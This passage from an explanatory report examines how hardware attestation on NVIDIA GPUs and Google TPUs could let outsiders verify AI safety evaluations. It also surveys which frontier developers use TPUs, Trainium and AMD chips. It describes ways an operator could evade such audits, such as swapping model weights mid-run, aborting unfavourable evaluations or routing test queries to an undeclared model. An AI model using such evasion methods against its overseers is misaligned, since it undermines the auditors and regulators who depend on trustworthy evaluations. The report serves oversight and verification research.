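# What can be verified on AI chips without mature confidential computing

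## What must an AI chip do to prove what it ran?

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI training and inference. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon Web Services (AWS) Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct GPUs. Hardware attestation lets such a chip, or the processor beside it, sign a statement about which device, firmware and software is running. The signing key is stored in the hardware, so someone who has never seen the machine can check the signature. Confidential computing combines attestation with isolation. The workload runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose memory and code the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and the TEE can prove its state to a remote party.

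Vendors market confidential computing to companies that hold regulated data, such as health records. It also has a use in AI governance. When a developer tests its own model for dangerous behaviour and publishes a score, an outside party such as a regulator or auditor may want proof that the stated model went through the stated evaluation. The developer will not hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The outside party may not want to hand over the test questions, since the developer could train on them. It also has no reason to trust the operator, meaning whoever controls the machine, which could be a cloud provider, the AI developer, or one company in both roles.

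*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this situation. A fresh TEE starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key, which it attests. The developer encrypts the model to that key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and the questions. Inside the TEE, the software takes a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes), runs the test in a sandbox, and releases one aggregate score. The attestation binds the score to those hashes and goes into a public log.

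The prototype worked but was slow. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on CPUs in AWS's Nitro Enclaves and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU without a TEE. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. The model had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory, so the auditor tested a slightly different model from the original. The protocol includes an extra attested step to show that the compressed model derives from the original. It also requires trusting the vendor of the secure hardware throughout. In the prototype that vendor was AWS, which also owned the machines.

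A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust even the vendor, because it would show mathematically that a computation ran correctly, without revealing the model. But according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. This is why there is interest in what the chips themselves can sign.

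### From a random number to a verdict

Attestation starts from a root of trust, the hardware component and key on which every later signature depends. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on the H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique key into fuses on each chip, and only a security processor can access it. At start-up, firmware stages check NVIDIA's signature on later stages before launching them, and the hardware takes measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings in use.

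The terms below come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which standardises internet protocols. The attester is the machine being examined, and it produces evidence. The verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result.

A check begins when the verifier sends the machine a random number, called a nonce. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* specifies a 32-byte nonce for NVIDIA GPUs. The evidence must incorporate the nonce. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains that this lets the verifier know the machine made the evidence for this check. Without the nonce, an operator could replay a good report from last month.

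The machine returns a chain of certificates. The H100's chain has five, running from the key that signs reports, through the identity of the individual chip, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a forged one. It checks the signatures along the chain and queries an online NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

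The verifier next checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 measurement records and data identifying the driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA publishes reference values, which are the measurements of approved firmware and software, in a set of signed files for each version. The verifier fetches the files for the reported versions, checks their signatures, and compares the records with the reference values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state. If all the records match, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

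A mismatch does not always mean tampering. Google Cloud warns customers that GPU attestation may fail on the record at index 9, and says that fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine clears the fault. Customers can tolerate this, but an audit would need a rule for handling an evaluation whose first attestation fails.

### Which chip, and which program

The exchange just described is device attestation. It shows that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware, but gives no information about which model the chip is running.

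Workload attestation has to come from the CPU side. It identifies the program, and also the model if the software measures it. The CPU protects a confidential virtual machine by isolating its memory from the host and encrypting it. AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. According to Google Cloud, TDX hardware measures the initial firmware into one register and the rest of the boot chain into others, and users can extend one further register with measurements of their own programs. Google Cloud describes AMD's hardware report as covering the hardware and firmware environment, so a deployment needs additional means to extend the chain of measurements to the program.

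NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* shows what that involves in a deployment with RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell cards and AMD processors. Someone must register the hash of the whole guest software image as a reference value before the key service releases the production key. The image has remote login disabled and no root shell. These restrictions matter because the measurement only covers the machine at start-up, and an administrator who could log in afterwards could change what it runs.

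Verifying the model's identity therefore depends on a chain of checks. The CPU attests to the software image. That software, which the auditor has read, hashes the weights and includes the hash in the evidence. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, links the GPU to this chain by opening an encrypted session with it. Google Cloud calls the official driver the root of trust for attesting the device. A verifier needs reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and needs to know that they belong to the same run.

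Even a perfect hash only identifies a file and doesn't show that the developer uses that file to serve customers. Schnabl and colleagues describe a separate protocol for checking this. The serving TEE compares the weights with the hash in the public log, stops if they differ, and returns an attestation with each answer. This requires much more of the hardware than a one-off test does, because the developer would have to serve its customers from attested machines.

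### Why a confidential CPU is not enough

A confidential CPU protects the program that sends work to the accelerator, but the accelerator does the model's arithmetic and needs the code and weights in its memory in plaintext. Gu and colleagues note that when a GPU is in its normal mode, a host administrator can freely read and change its control registers and memory over PCIe, the bus between CPU and GPU. The CPU could therefore sign a valid report while the operator copied the weights off the GPU, or replaced them partway through the run with those of a better-behaved model. Cloud customers worry about theft, but substitution is worse for a safety evaluation because the score would then belong to an undeclared model.

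The H100 sets aside a large share of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region. NVIDIA's engineers write in ACM Queue that firewalls keep the CPU and neighbouring GPUs out of it. The chip does not encrypt this memory. NVIDIA reasons that an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe the connections inside, and its threat model excludes such an attack.

Data moving between the GPU and the host needs separate protection because the GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory and the CPU cannot read the GPU's protected region. The two sides agree on keys when the driver starts. The sender encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory. The receiver then reads it, checks that it hasn't been altered, and decrypts it. A counter that advances with every message prevents old messages from being replayed. Newer standards would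 let the GPU access private memory directly over an encrypted bus, but the CPU must support this too.

Scale-up links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, are fast connections that let many accelerators work as one machine. A model too large for one GPU is split across several, and the intermediate results of every step cross these links. Neither the CPU's protection nor the GPU's firewall stops someone with access to the links, for instance at the switches, from reading or altering those results.

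### Six tests

These requirements can be put as six conditions on any AI chip:

1. The accelerator isolates its memory from the host.
2. The host link encrypts and authenticates what crosses it.
3. The scale-up links have protection of their own, so that a model spread over several chips is as safe as a model on one.
4. The device signs evidence with a hardware-rooted key.
5. An outsider can check that evidence with published certificates and reference values.
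6. The feature is on sale, and independent researchers have tested it.

Tests 1 to 4 concern engineering, and a vendor could meet them all with a closed system whose evidence only the vendor can interpret. That would be of little use to an auditor, so test 5 is separate. Test 6 is included because announcements in this field come well before working drivers. The list omits workload attestation because the CPU and the software around the accelerator provide it. A chip that meets all six tests makes it possible to prove a full-speed evaluation, but someone still has to build the measured software that produces the proof.

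### NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips as the yardstick

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and continued it with Blackwell (B200 and B300). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is the company's own account of both. According to the document's history, early access was in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. The outside evidence on Blackwell comes mainly from two preprints on performance, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

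| Test | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory isolation | Yes, by firewall, without encryption | Yes, by the same method |
| 2. Host link | Yes, through encrypted staging buffers | Yes, in the same way; NVIDIA has announced a direct encrypted path |
| 3. Scale-up links | No encryption; one tenant must take all eight GPUs | Encryption for up to eight GPUs |
| 4. Hardware-rooted signature | Yes | Yes |
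| 5. Checks by an outsider | Yes, against NVIDIA's reference values | Yes for the GPUs, no for the B300's switch routing |
| 6. On sale and tested | On sale; security study in 2025 | On sale; the 2026 studies tested performance and basic function |

The two generations differ most in multi-GPU use. When Gu and colleagues did their experiments, the Hopper software allowed one confidential GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later released Protected PCIe for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers, and Lenovo publishes instructions for setting it up on its own machines. This mode assigns all eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential virtual machine, and the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. NVLink traffic stays unencrypted because no other tenant shares the links. That is reasonable if the threat is another cloud tenant, but it doesn't protect against an operator who attaches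 a probe to the board.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, but the feature arrived after the chips shipped. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user cannot get NVLink to appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine, and NVIDIA tells them to wait for an upcoming release. A later post reports working eight-GPU B200 systems on the 590 driver. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run inference and training on eight B200s with encrypted links.

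Yin and Wang tested the B300, where several tenants can share one set of switches. Two confidential GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. Four GPUs started with healthy links, but a software problem prevented Yin and Wang from running a workload on them, and a bug in the host's management software blocked the eight-GPU case. They also found that a tenant can verify the CPU, the GPUs and the visible state of the links, but not the Fabric Manager (the host program that divides up the switches) or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic may go. They conclude that this control plane is, for now, "host-trusted".

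Neither team measured traffic between servers, so their results don't cover jobs that spread beyond one eight-GPU machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack, but that is a product page, and test 6 requires stronger evidence.

The slowdown from confidential computing looks like a minor obstacle. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3% in inference and 10 to 13% in training on well-configured systems, while Yin and Wang report losses of 13 to 27% in several serving workloads. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because both teams find that the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed and that most of the loss comes from how standard serving software moves data to and from the chip, which better settings can largely fix. The figures still call for some caution, because both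 teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang describe their headline numbers as single runs. More important for an auditor, Asad and Grunseid state that their study "does not audit any security property", so it assumes the protection works and measures only the slowdown.

The study that did look at security, by Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University, found only one open-source component, the GPU's kernel driver module. The chip's firmware and the part of the CUDA driver that launches computations are closed, so the researchers had to offer "well-reasoned speculations" about both. They could not establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents conflict with one of its presentations.

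The parts of the H100's confidential mode that researchers could test held up fairly well, though some questions remain. They wrote a program that read the GPU's whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what they are. Commands to the GPU are encrypted but their headers are not, so a host could sometimes infer the type of command. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones. These leaks reveal information about the work, but none let the researchers alter a computation. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

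Even with good certificates, the closed firmware limits how well the chip can do on test 5. A verifier can establish that the firmware is the version NVIDIA approved, but an outsider has to take NVIDIA's word for what that firmware does.

### When the operator is the suspect

NVIDIA designed this system to protect a customer from the cloud provider. Its threat model treats the host as hostile and the customer's virtual machine as trusted, and Gu and colleagues describe a sequence in which the verifier runs inside that virtual machine. In an audit, the developer under examination is the customer, and quite possibly the host as well, so running the verifier there would leave the developer to check its own equipment. The outside auditor must either send its own nonce and check the raw evidence on its own computer, or confirm from the CPU's report that the virtual machine contained an unaltered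 verifier.

Physical access is also a more serious threat in an audit than in the cloud. Nertney and Mandakolathur count basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe bus, among the threats that the design covers, but put sophisticated ones out of scope. A cloud customer can tolerate that exclusion because a large provider has a reputation to lose and little to gain from attacking one tenant's server. A developer under audit has a direct interest in the score, and has unsupervised access to the machine in its own data centre for as long as it likes. Similarly, a cloud customer who mostly trusts the provider may accept that the B300's Fabric Manager is host software that nobody can attest, but in an audit the party under suspicion controls that software.

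Denial of service is out of scope too, since anyone who controls a machine can switch it off. A customer would notice and complain, but a developer could switch off the machine to stop an evaluation that was going badly, leave no signed result, and try again with another version of the model. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues contains a possible remedy, although they do not present it as one. The auditor uploads the encrypted questions to each fresh TEE, so it knows how many runs have started and could count every missing result as a failure.

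A protocol of this kind provides evidence only about the machines that take part in it. A developer could attest to what one server ran while running a different model on the server next to it, using accelerators that sign nothing. How much a scheme proves about a developer therefore depends on which chips that developer uses.

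## Which frontier developers rely on TPUs, Trainium and AMD GPUs?

Google designs the TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon designs Trainium, and both companies use the chips themselves and rent them to others. AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to outside buyers, as NVIDIA does. Four of the five largest frontier developers use or have ordered at least one of these alternatives to NVIDIA. The exception is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, whose known clusters use only NVIDIA GPUs.

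Public evidence about who uses which chip is uneven. Companies often announce contracts and give their size in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes, according to AMD executives quoted in Financial Express' *AMD to sell Anthropic servers worth tens of billions*. But a contract can take years to produce working machines, and several of the contracts below are for chips that were not yet on the market when the companies signed. Counts of installed chips come mostly from outside estimates. Companies seldom say which chips trained a particular model, although that information would be the most useful to an auditor.

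### How compute divides by chip family

The most detailed independent estimate is *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. It converts every chip into a number of NVIDIA H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each is specified to perform. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Actual performance also depends on memory and software.

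A chart on Voronoi, a data graphics site, compares the chips that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total. Google shipped 976,000 (about 22%), AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000 (about 5% each), and Huawei 132,000 (about 3%).

A developer can depend heavily on a chip family with a small market share. Trainium made up about 5% of those shipments but accounted for about half the power of one leading developer's fleet. Epoch AI is also less confident in its sales estimates for Trainium than for any other family, because outside analysts give it little coverage.

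### Google DeepMind

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three-quarters of Google's share. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on NVIDIA.

These figures describe Google as a whole. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares the chips with cloud customers and with products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's share is 46% of the working fleet at the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 67%. Epoch AI describes DeepMind as primarily a user of TPUs, but its estimate combines research, training and serving, so it doesn't show whether the mix of chips differs between them.

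Google has a strong financial reason to prefer its own chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than NVIDIA's GB200, which has similar specifications. Google still wants more NVIDIA capacity and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most varied chip fleet of the five developers. In April 2026 it said that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). AMD GPUs also appear in the S-1 it published in October, the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing gives no breakdown by chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

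Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for 52% of the power of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with a range of 35 to 70%. NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs made up the rest. Trainium2's share of computing capacity was lower, at about 46%, because the chip does less arithmetic per watt. Both inputs are rough. The fleet's total power, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI inferred the Trainium share from the size of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI counts about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the project's Indiana campus alone. Anthropic (2026) reported in April 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

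Anthropic's agreements for future capacity are several times larger than that fleet:

- **Trainium.** The agreement of 20 April 2026 secures up to 5 gigawatts and commits Anthropic to spending more than $100 billion over ten years. It covers Trainium2 to Trainium4, and Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026.
- **TPUs.** An agreement of October 2025 provides 1 gigawatt during 2026. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs with Google, has since disclosed that Anthropic will receive about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, as CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports. This comes on top of the first gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.
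- **AMD.** On 22 July 2026 AMD announced up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450-series GPUs, with deployment of the first gigawatt to begin in the first half of 2027. AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The companies disclosed that Anthropic already used an earlier AMD chip, the MI355X, but not how many or for what.

Anthropic is also adding NVIDIA capacity. In May 2026 it leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. Later agreements with SpaceX bring the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

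Many of these announcements give "up to" figures, so Anthropic could take less. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under commitments in the amended S-1, the company owes minimum payments even for capacity it never uses. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. These sums don't show how much will go to TPUs or Trainium, because Anthropic also rents NVIDIA GPUs from Google and Amazon.

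An auditor would have trouble tying a particular Claude model to a particular chip. The S-1 describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and UA.News reports that Anthropic has built its own software layer to distribute work across all four chip families. Anthropic does not say in either of its April announcements which chips trained which version of Claude.

Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. An audit that attested only the machines serving customers would therefore miss most of the company's computing. Some of the serving also takes place on platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that this made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and notes that a developer may lack operational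 control over such machines.

Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Financial Express, relaying Reuters, reports that part of the AMD hardware will go into them. Partners will provide the buildings, power and day-to-day operations, but Anthropic would probably still have more control over these machines than an ordinary cloud customer has, which makes the threat from a dishonest operator harder to dismiss.

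### OpenAI

OpenAI mainly used NVIDIA GPUs at the end of 2025, when it disclosed a total of 1.9 gigawatts. It rents nearly all of this from cloud companies, mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI assumes that none of OpenAI's orders for other chips had reached significant scale by then. The delivery dates make this assumption reasonable, but nobody outside the company has published a count of its chips.

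One of those orders is with AMD. On 6 October 2025, AMD (2025) announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants for up to roughly 10% of its stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, so OpenAI has a financial stake in AMD's success.

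OpenAI's commitment to use Trainium comes from its second agreement with Amazon. The first, for $38 billion in November 2025, gave OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips in Amazon's data centres (Fortune, 2025). The second, on 27 February 2026, expanded the first by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 (OpenAI, 2026). The companies expect Trainium4 deliveries to begin in 2027.

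OpenAI says the Trainium capacity is for Frontier (its platform for running AI agents in businesses), a related system that lets agents keep context between tasks, and "other advanced workloads". The first two are forms of serving. The third could include training, but OpenAI names no model that it intends to train on Trainium.

OpenAI has ordered about 8 gigawatts of AMD and Trainium chips combined, more than four times the capacity of its whole fleet at the end of 2025. It could therefore go from relying almost entirely on NVIDIA to using a heavily mixed fleet within a few years, even if the chips arrive late.

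### Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Meta already owns many AMD chips. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 20% of its compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, and that NVIDIA supplied nearly all the rest. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI (2026) relied mainly on 2024 figures that attribute most AMD Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft, and extrapolated them to 2025. Meta also uses much of its compute to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many AMD chips Meta's frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, has.

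Meta's disclosed training runs used NVIDIA chips. Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, trained on 16,000 H100s, and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, trained on 32,000. The evidence suggests that Meta will use AMD GPUs for inference, which means running finished models. In Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*, the two companies describe an agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations, beginning with a custom GPU based on the MI450 that is due to start shipping in the second half of 2026. In HotHardware's *AMD Inks Massive Meta AI Deal To Deploy 6 Gigawatts Of GPUs*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents the deal as a way to deploy "efficient inference compute". Meta also has a six-year, $10 billion cloud contract with Google, but Epoch AI does not specify which chips it covers, so the contract is weak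 evidence that Meta relies on TPUs.

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft owns mainly NVIDIA chips, with some from AMD. The estimates don't show which chips Microsoft used to train its own models. Microsoft may matter more to an audit as an operator than as a developer, since both OpenAI and Anthropic rent machines from it.

SpaceXAI is the clearest example of a developer that relies on NVIDIA. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 held another 110,000 Blackwell GPUs. The company trained an earlier model, Grok 2, on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. SpaceX now rents much of the Colossus hardware to other developers, so an attestation scheme for these machines would cover some of Anthropic's work as well as SpaceXAI's.

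### The record by developer

| Developer | Chips in use | Non-NVIDIA capacity on order | Training or serving | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Mainly TPUs, some NVIDIA | Google supplies its own TPUs | Both; no split by chip | Good for Google as a whole; an estimate for the lab |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs, NVIDIA, some AMD | Up to 5 GW Trainium, about 4.5 GW TPUs, up to 2 GW AMD | Both on the first three; current use of AMD not stated | Strong on the types of chip and the contracts; shares are estimates |
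| OpenAI | Mainly NVIDIA at the end of 2025 | 6 GW AMD, about 2 GW Trainium, 10 GW custom Broadcom chips | Trainium chiefly for serving; AMD not stated | Strong on the contracts; the 2025 mix is partly an assumption |
| Meta | About 80% NVIDIA, 20% AMD | 6 GW AMD | Llama 3 405B trained on NVIDIA; new AMD chips for serving | Strong on the named model; the AMD share is an extrapolation |
| Microsoft | Mainly NVIDIA, some AMD | Not established | No split by chip | Weak for its own models |
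| SpaceXAI | NVIDIA | None in Epoch AI's account | Grok 2 trained on NVIDIA | Strong; based largely on company statements |

TPUs, AMD GPUs and Anthropic's Trainium chips supplied roughly 31% to 42% of the computing power of five frontier developers in December 2025, if DeepMind and Meta's lab had the same mix of chips as their parent companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for that month, in H100 equivalents, of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, or about 6.1 million in total. The 31% figure leaves out Anthropic's TPUs, which Epoch AI doesn't separate from the company's NVIDIA GPUs. The 42% figure assumes that everything in Anthropic's fleet other than Trainium was a TPU. The true share could lie outside this range because the inputs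 are uncertain. DeepMind's compute alone could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

The orders suggest that these chips will matter more in future. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have contracts for up to 25.5 gigawatts of Trainium, TPUs and AMD GPUs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 3.3 gigawatts of all chips at the end of 2025. But the contracts run for different periods and developers are also buying more from NVIDIA, so we can't forecast market share from the totals.

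### Other chips

Several other accelerators have a smaller or less visible role at the frontier. Microsoft has its own chip, Maia, and Meta has MTIA, but Epoch AI leaves both out of its ownership figures because the two companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. OpenAI plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips designed by Broadcom, starting in the second half of 2026. Huawei's Ascend chips go to customers in China, whom Epoch AI counts as a single group, so its figures don't show which Chinese developers depend on them. Epoch AI's data cover quantities and owners but not security features, so they don't show whether any of these chips supports confidential computing.

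## Can an outsider verify what runs on a Google TPU?

Google can verify what runs on its own TPUs, but as of mid-November 2026 it has not shown that anyone else can do so independently. Since November 2025 it has used attestation on TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that processes phone users' sensitive data with its Gemini models. Google checks the evidence itself, against reference values it keeps internal. In November 2026 it announced TPU 8tx, a confidential computing system for cloud customers, but has not put it on sale.

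### From the phone to the TPU

Private AI Compute handles tasks that need a larger model than a phone can run. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, its first uses included suggestions in the Magic Cue feature of Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app. In the service's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that nobody except the user, not even Google, can access the data.

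Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe the system in more detail. They work for NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired to review it before launch. Their report and Google's brief together give this route for a query:

1. The phone proves that it is a genuine device and obtains an anonymous token. Google signs the token without seeing it, so it can't later connect the token to the phone.
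2. The phone sends its traffic through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google.
3. A front-end server receives the query over an encrypted connection. This server runs in a confidential virtual machine under AMD SEV-SNP.
4. The front-end server forwards the query over ALTS, Google's internal encryption protocol, to a second group of SEV-SNP servers, which choose a TPU machine.
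5. The TPU machine runs the model. It belongs to what Google calls its "hardened TPU platform".
6. The response passes through a filter, which checks it against Google's content policies and for copyrighted material, and then returns to the phone.

The phone trusts the front-end server because Google builds a public key into the phone's software. The matching private key stays in an internal Google service called Keystore, which uses it on a server's behalf only if the server presents a valid authorisation token. Borg Prime, the internal system that schedules every task on Google's network, issues that token only after checking the server's attestation report.

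The servers deeper in the system also depend on Borg Prime. Each creates a key pair when it starts, and Borg Prime signs the public key after verifying that the server is genuine and runs the right software. Other servers then accept Borg Prime's signature. The phone relies on a chain of Google systems that have each vouched for the next, and never examines the TPU's evidence itself.

If an auditor sent test questions through this service, the relay and the anonymous tokens would make it hard for Google to recognise the auditor and supply a better-behaved model. But the auditor would be testing the model together with the filter in the last step, so a model that gave dangerous answers could look safe.

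### What makes the TPU platform "hardened"

Google describes the TPU platform's privacy and security as "comparable to a typical TEE". It calls the technology the Titanium Intelligence Enclave and dates it to Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, when Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware. Google has published little about how the enclave works inside the chip, but it does describe four protections around it.

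Google's servers have a root of trust in Titan, the company's own security chip, which gets its keys at the factory. Attestation covers the machine's software, from the first modifiable code up to the operating system. If attestation succeeds, Google gives the server a secret key, and clients communicate only with servers that can show they control such a key.

Google also removes shell access, even for emergencies, so administrators can't open a command line on a running machine and start a program of their choice. For repairs, Anderson and colleagues describe broader administrator rights that apply while the service is loading. Google told them that entering this state requires a fresh installation and that administrators can't use it to reach data while the service is loaded. The reviewers found the written rules appropriate but did not examine how Google implements them.

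Binary authorisation restricts which programs can run. Google's production systems accept only signed and approved code with validated configurations, and schedule Private AI Compute programs only on machines that already run the intended software.

The last protection is the physical security of Google's guarded data centres. Google also says that it hardens its systems with memory encryption and with a unit that restricts which parts of memory a device can reach. It does not specify whether the encryption covers the TPU's own memory, which holds the model's weights during a run. NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's own memory, but it has explained how firewalls keep the host out.

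A conventional TEE protects data even from a hostile host, whereas these measures depend on the host being trustworthy. Google describes the TPU host as trustworthy because it can run only approved software and nobody can log in. Google's diagram labels the front-end servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and the TPU machines with Titan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the machines for the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, have Intel Xeon hosts, so SEV-SNP can't isolate them.

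A locked-down host can be very secure in practice, but a verifier has to trust much more software, because a flaw in the host's operating system could expose the model or let someone replace it. The chip may also have hardware barriers against its host, as the word "enclave" suggests, but Google hasn't published a description that would let an outsider judge them.

Google encrypts traffic between the machines in the service, and those machines attest to one another before they exchange data. However, TPUs within a pod (9,216 chips for Ironwood) send intermediate results directly to each other over Google's inter-chip interconnect. Google's brief doesn't mention encryption on these scale-up links, so there is no public basis for saying that a model spread over many TPUs has the same protection as a model on one.

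### Who checks the evidence

Google compares each machine's attestation with reference values that it does not publish. For outsiders, it publishes a hash of each server application binary in a public ledger before the binary handles any traffic.

The ledger has some value to an auditor. If Google hands over a binary, the auditor can hash it and check whether it matches an entry, and Google can't later claim it published a different one. The session software that connects phones to the service is open source. Pixel owners can also see in their network logs when their phone used the service.

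None of this shows that a particular TPU was running a particular binary at a particular time. The attestation evidence that proves this goes to Borg Prime. Anderson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could check whether anyone had compromised the components.

Google also describes the ledger as a list of application binaries and doesn't mention the weights of the Gemini models, a gap that matters more for safety evaluations than for privacy. A server program can stay the same while the model it loads changes, so even a full ledger of programs could leave an auditor unable to tell which version of Gemini produced an answer. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether some binaries depend on configuration packages that affect security but do not appear in the log.

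Google designed the system to stop a rogue employee. According to Anderson and colleagues, user data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. They say Borg Prime could then issue a fraudulent token to a modified front-end server, which would copy the data elsewhere. Google could use the same power to send an auditor's questions to an undeclared model. When the model under test is Gemini, Google is the developer, the operator, the chip's designer and the verifier.

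The reviewers do not regard this as carelessness, because they argue that whoever builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data, since a chip has to work on unencrypted data. In theory, this problem could be avoided with fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, or by splitting the computation among several independent companies that each see only disguised data. But AI inference is millions to billions of times more demanding than the simple tasks these methods can handle today. The reviewers therefore conclude that users must trust the hardware vendor, and that a central gatekeeper suits this situation well.

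Their argument holds for secrets but is weaker for audits. A vendor that controls the hardware could always cheat, but that doesn't mean only the vendor can check the evidence. NVIDIA could in principle put a back door in an H100, yet it publishes reference values. Google could publish the equivalent for TPUs without solving the problem of vendor cheating.

### What NCC Group examined

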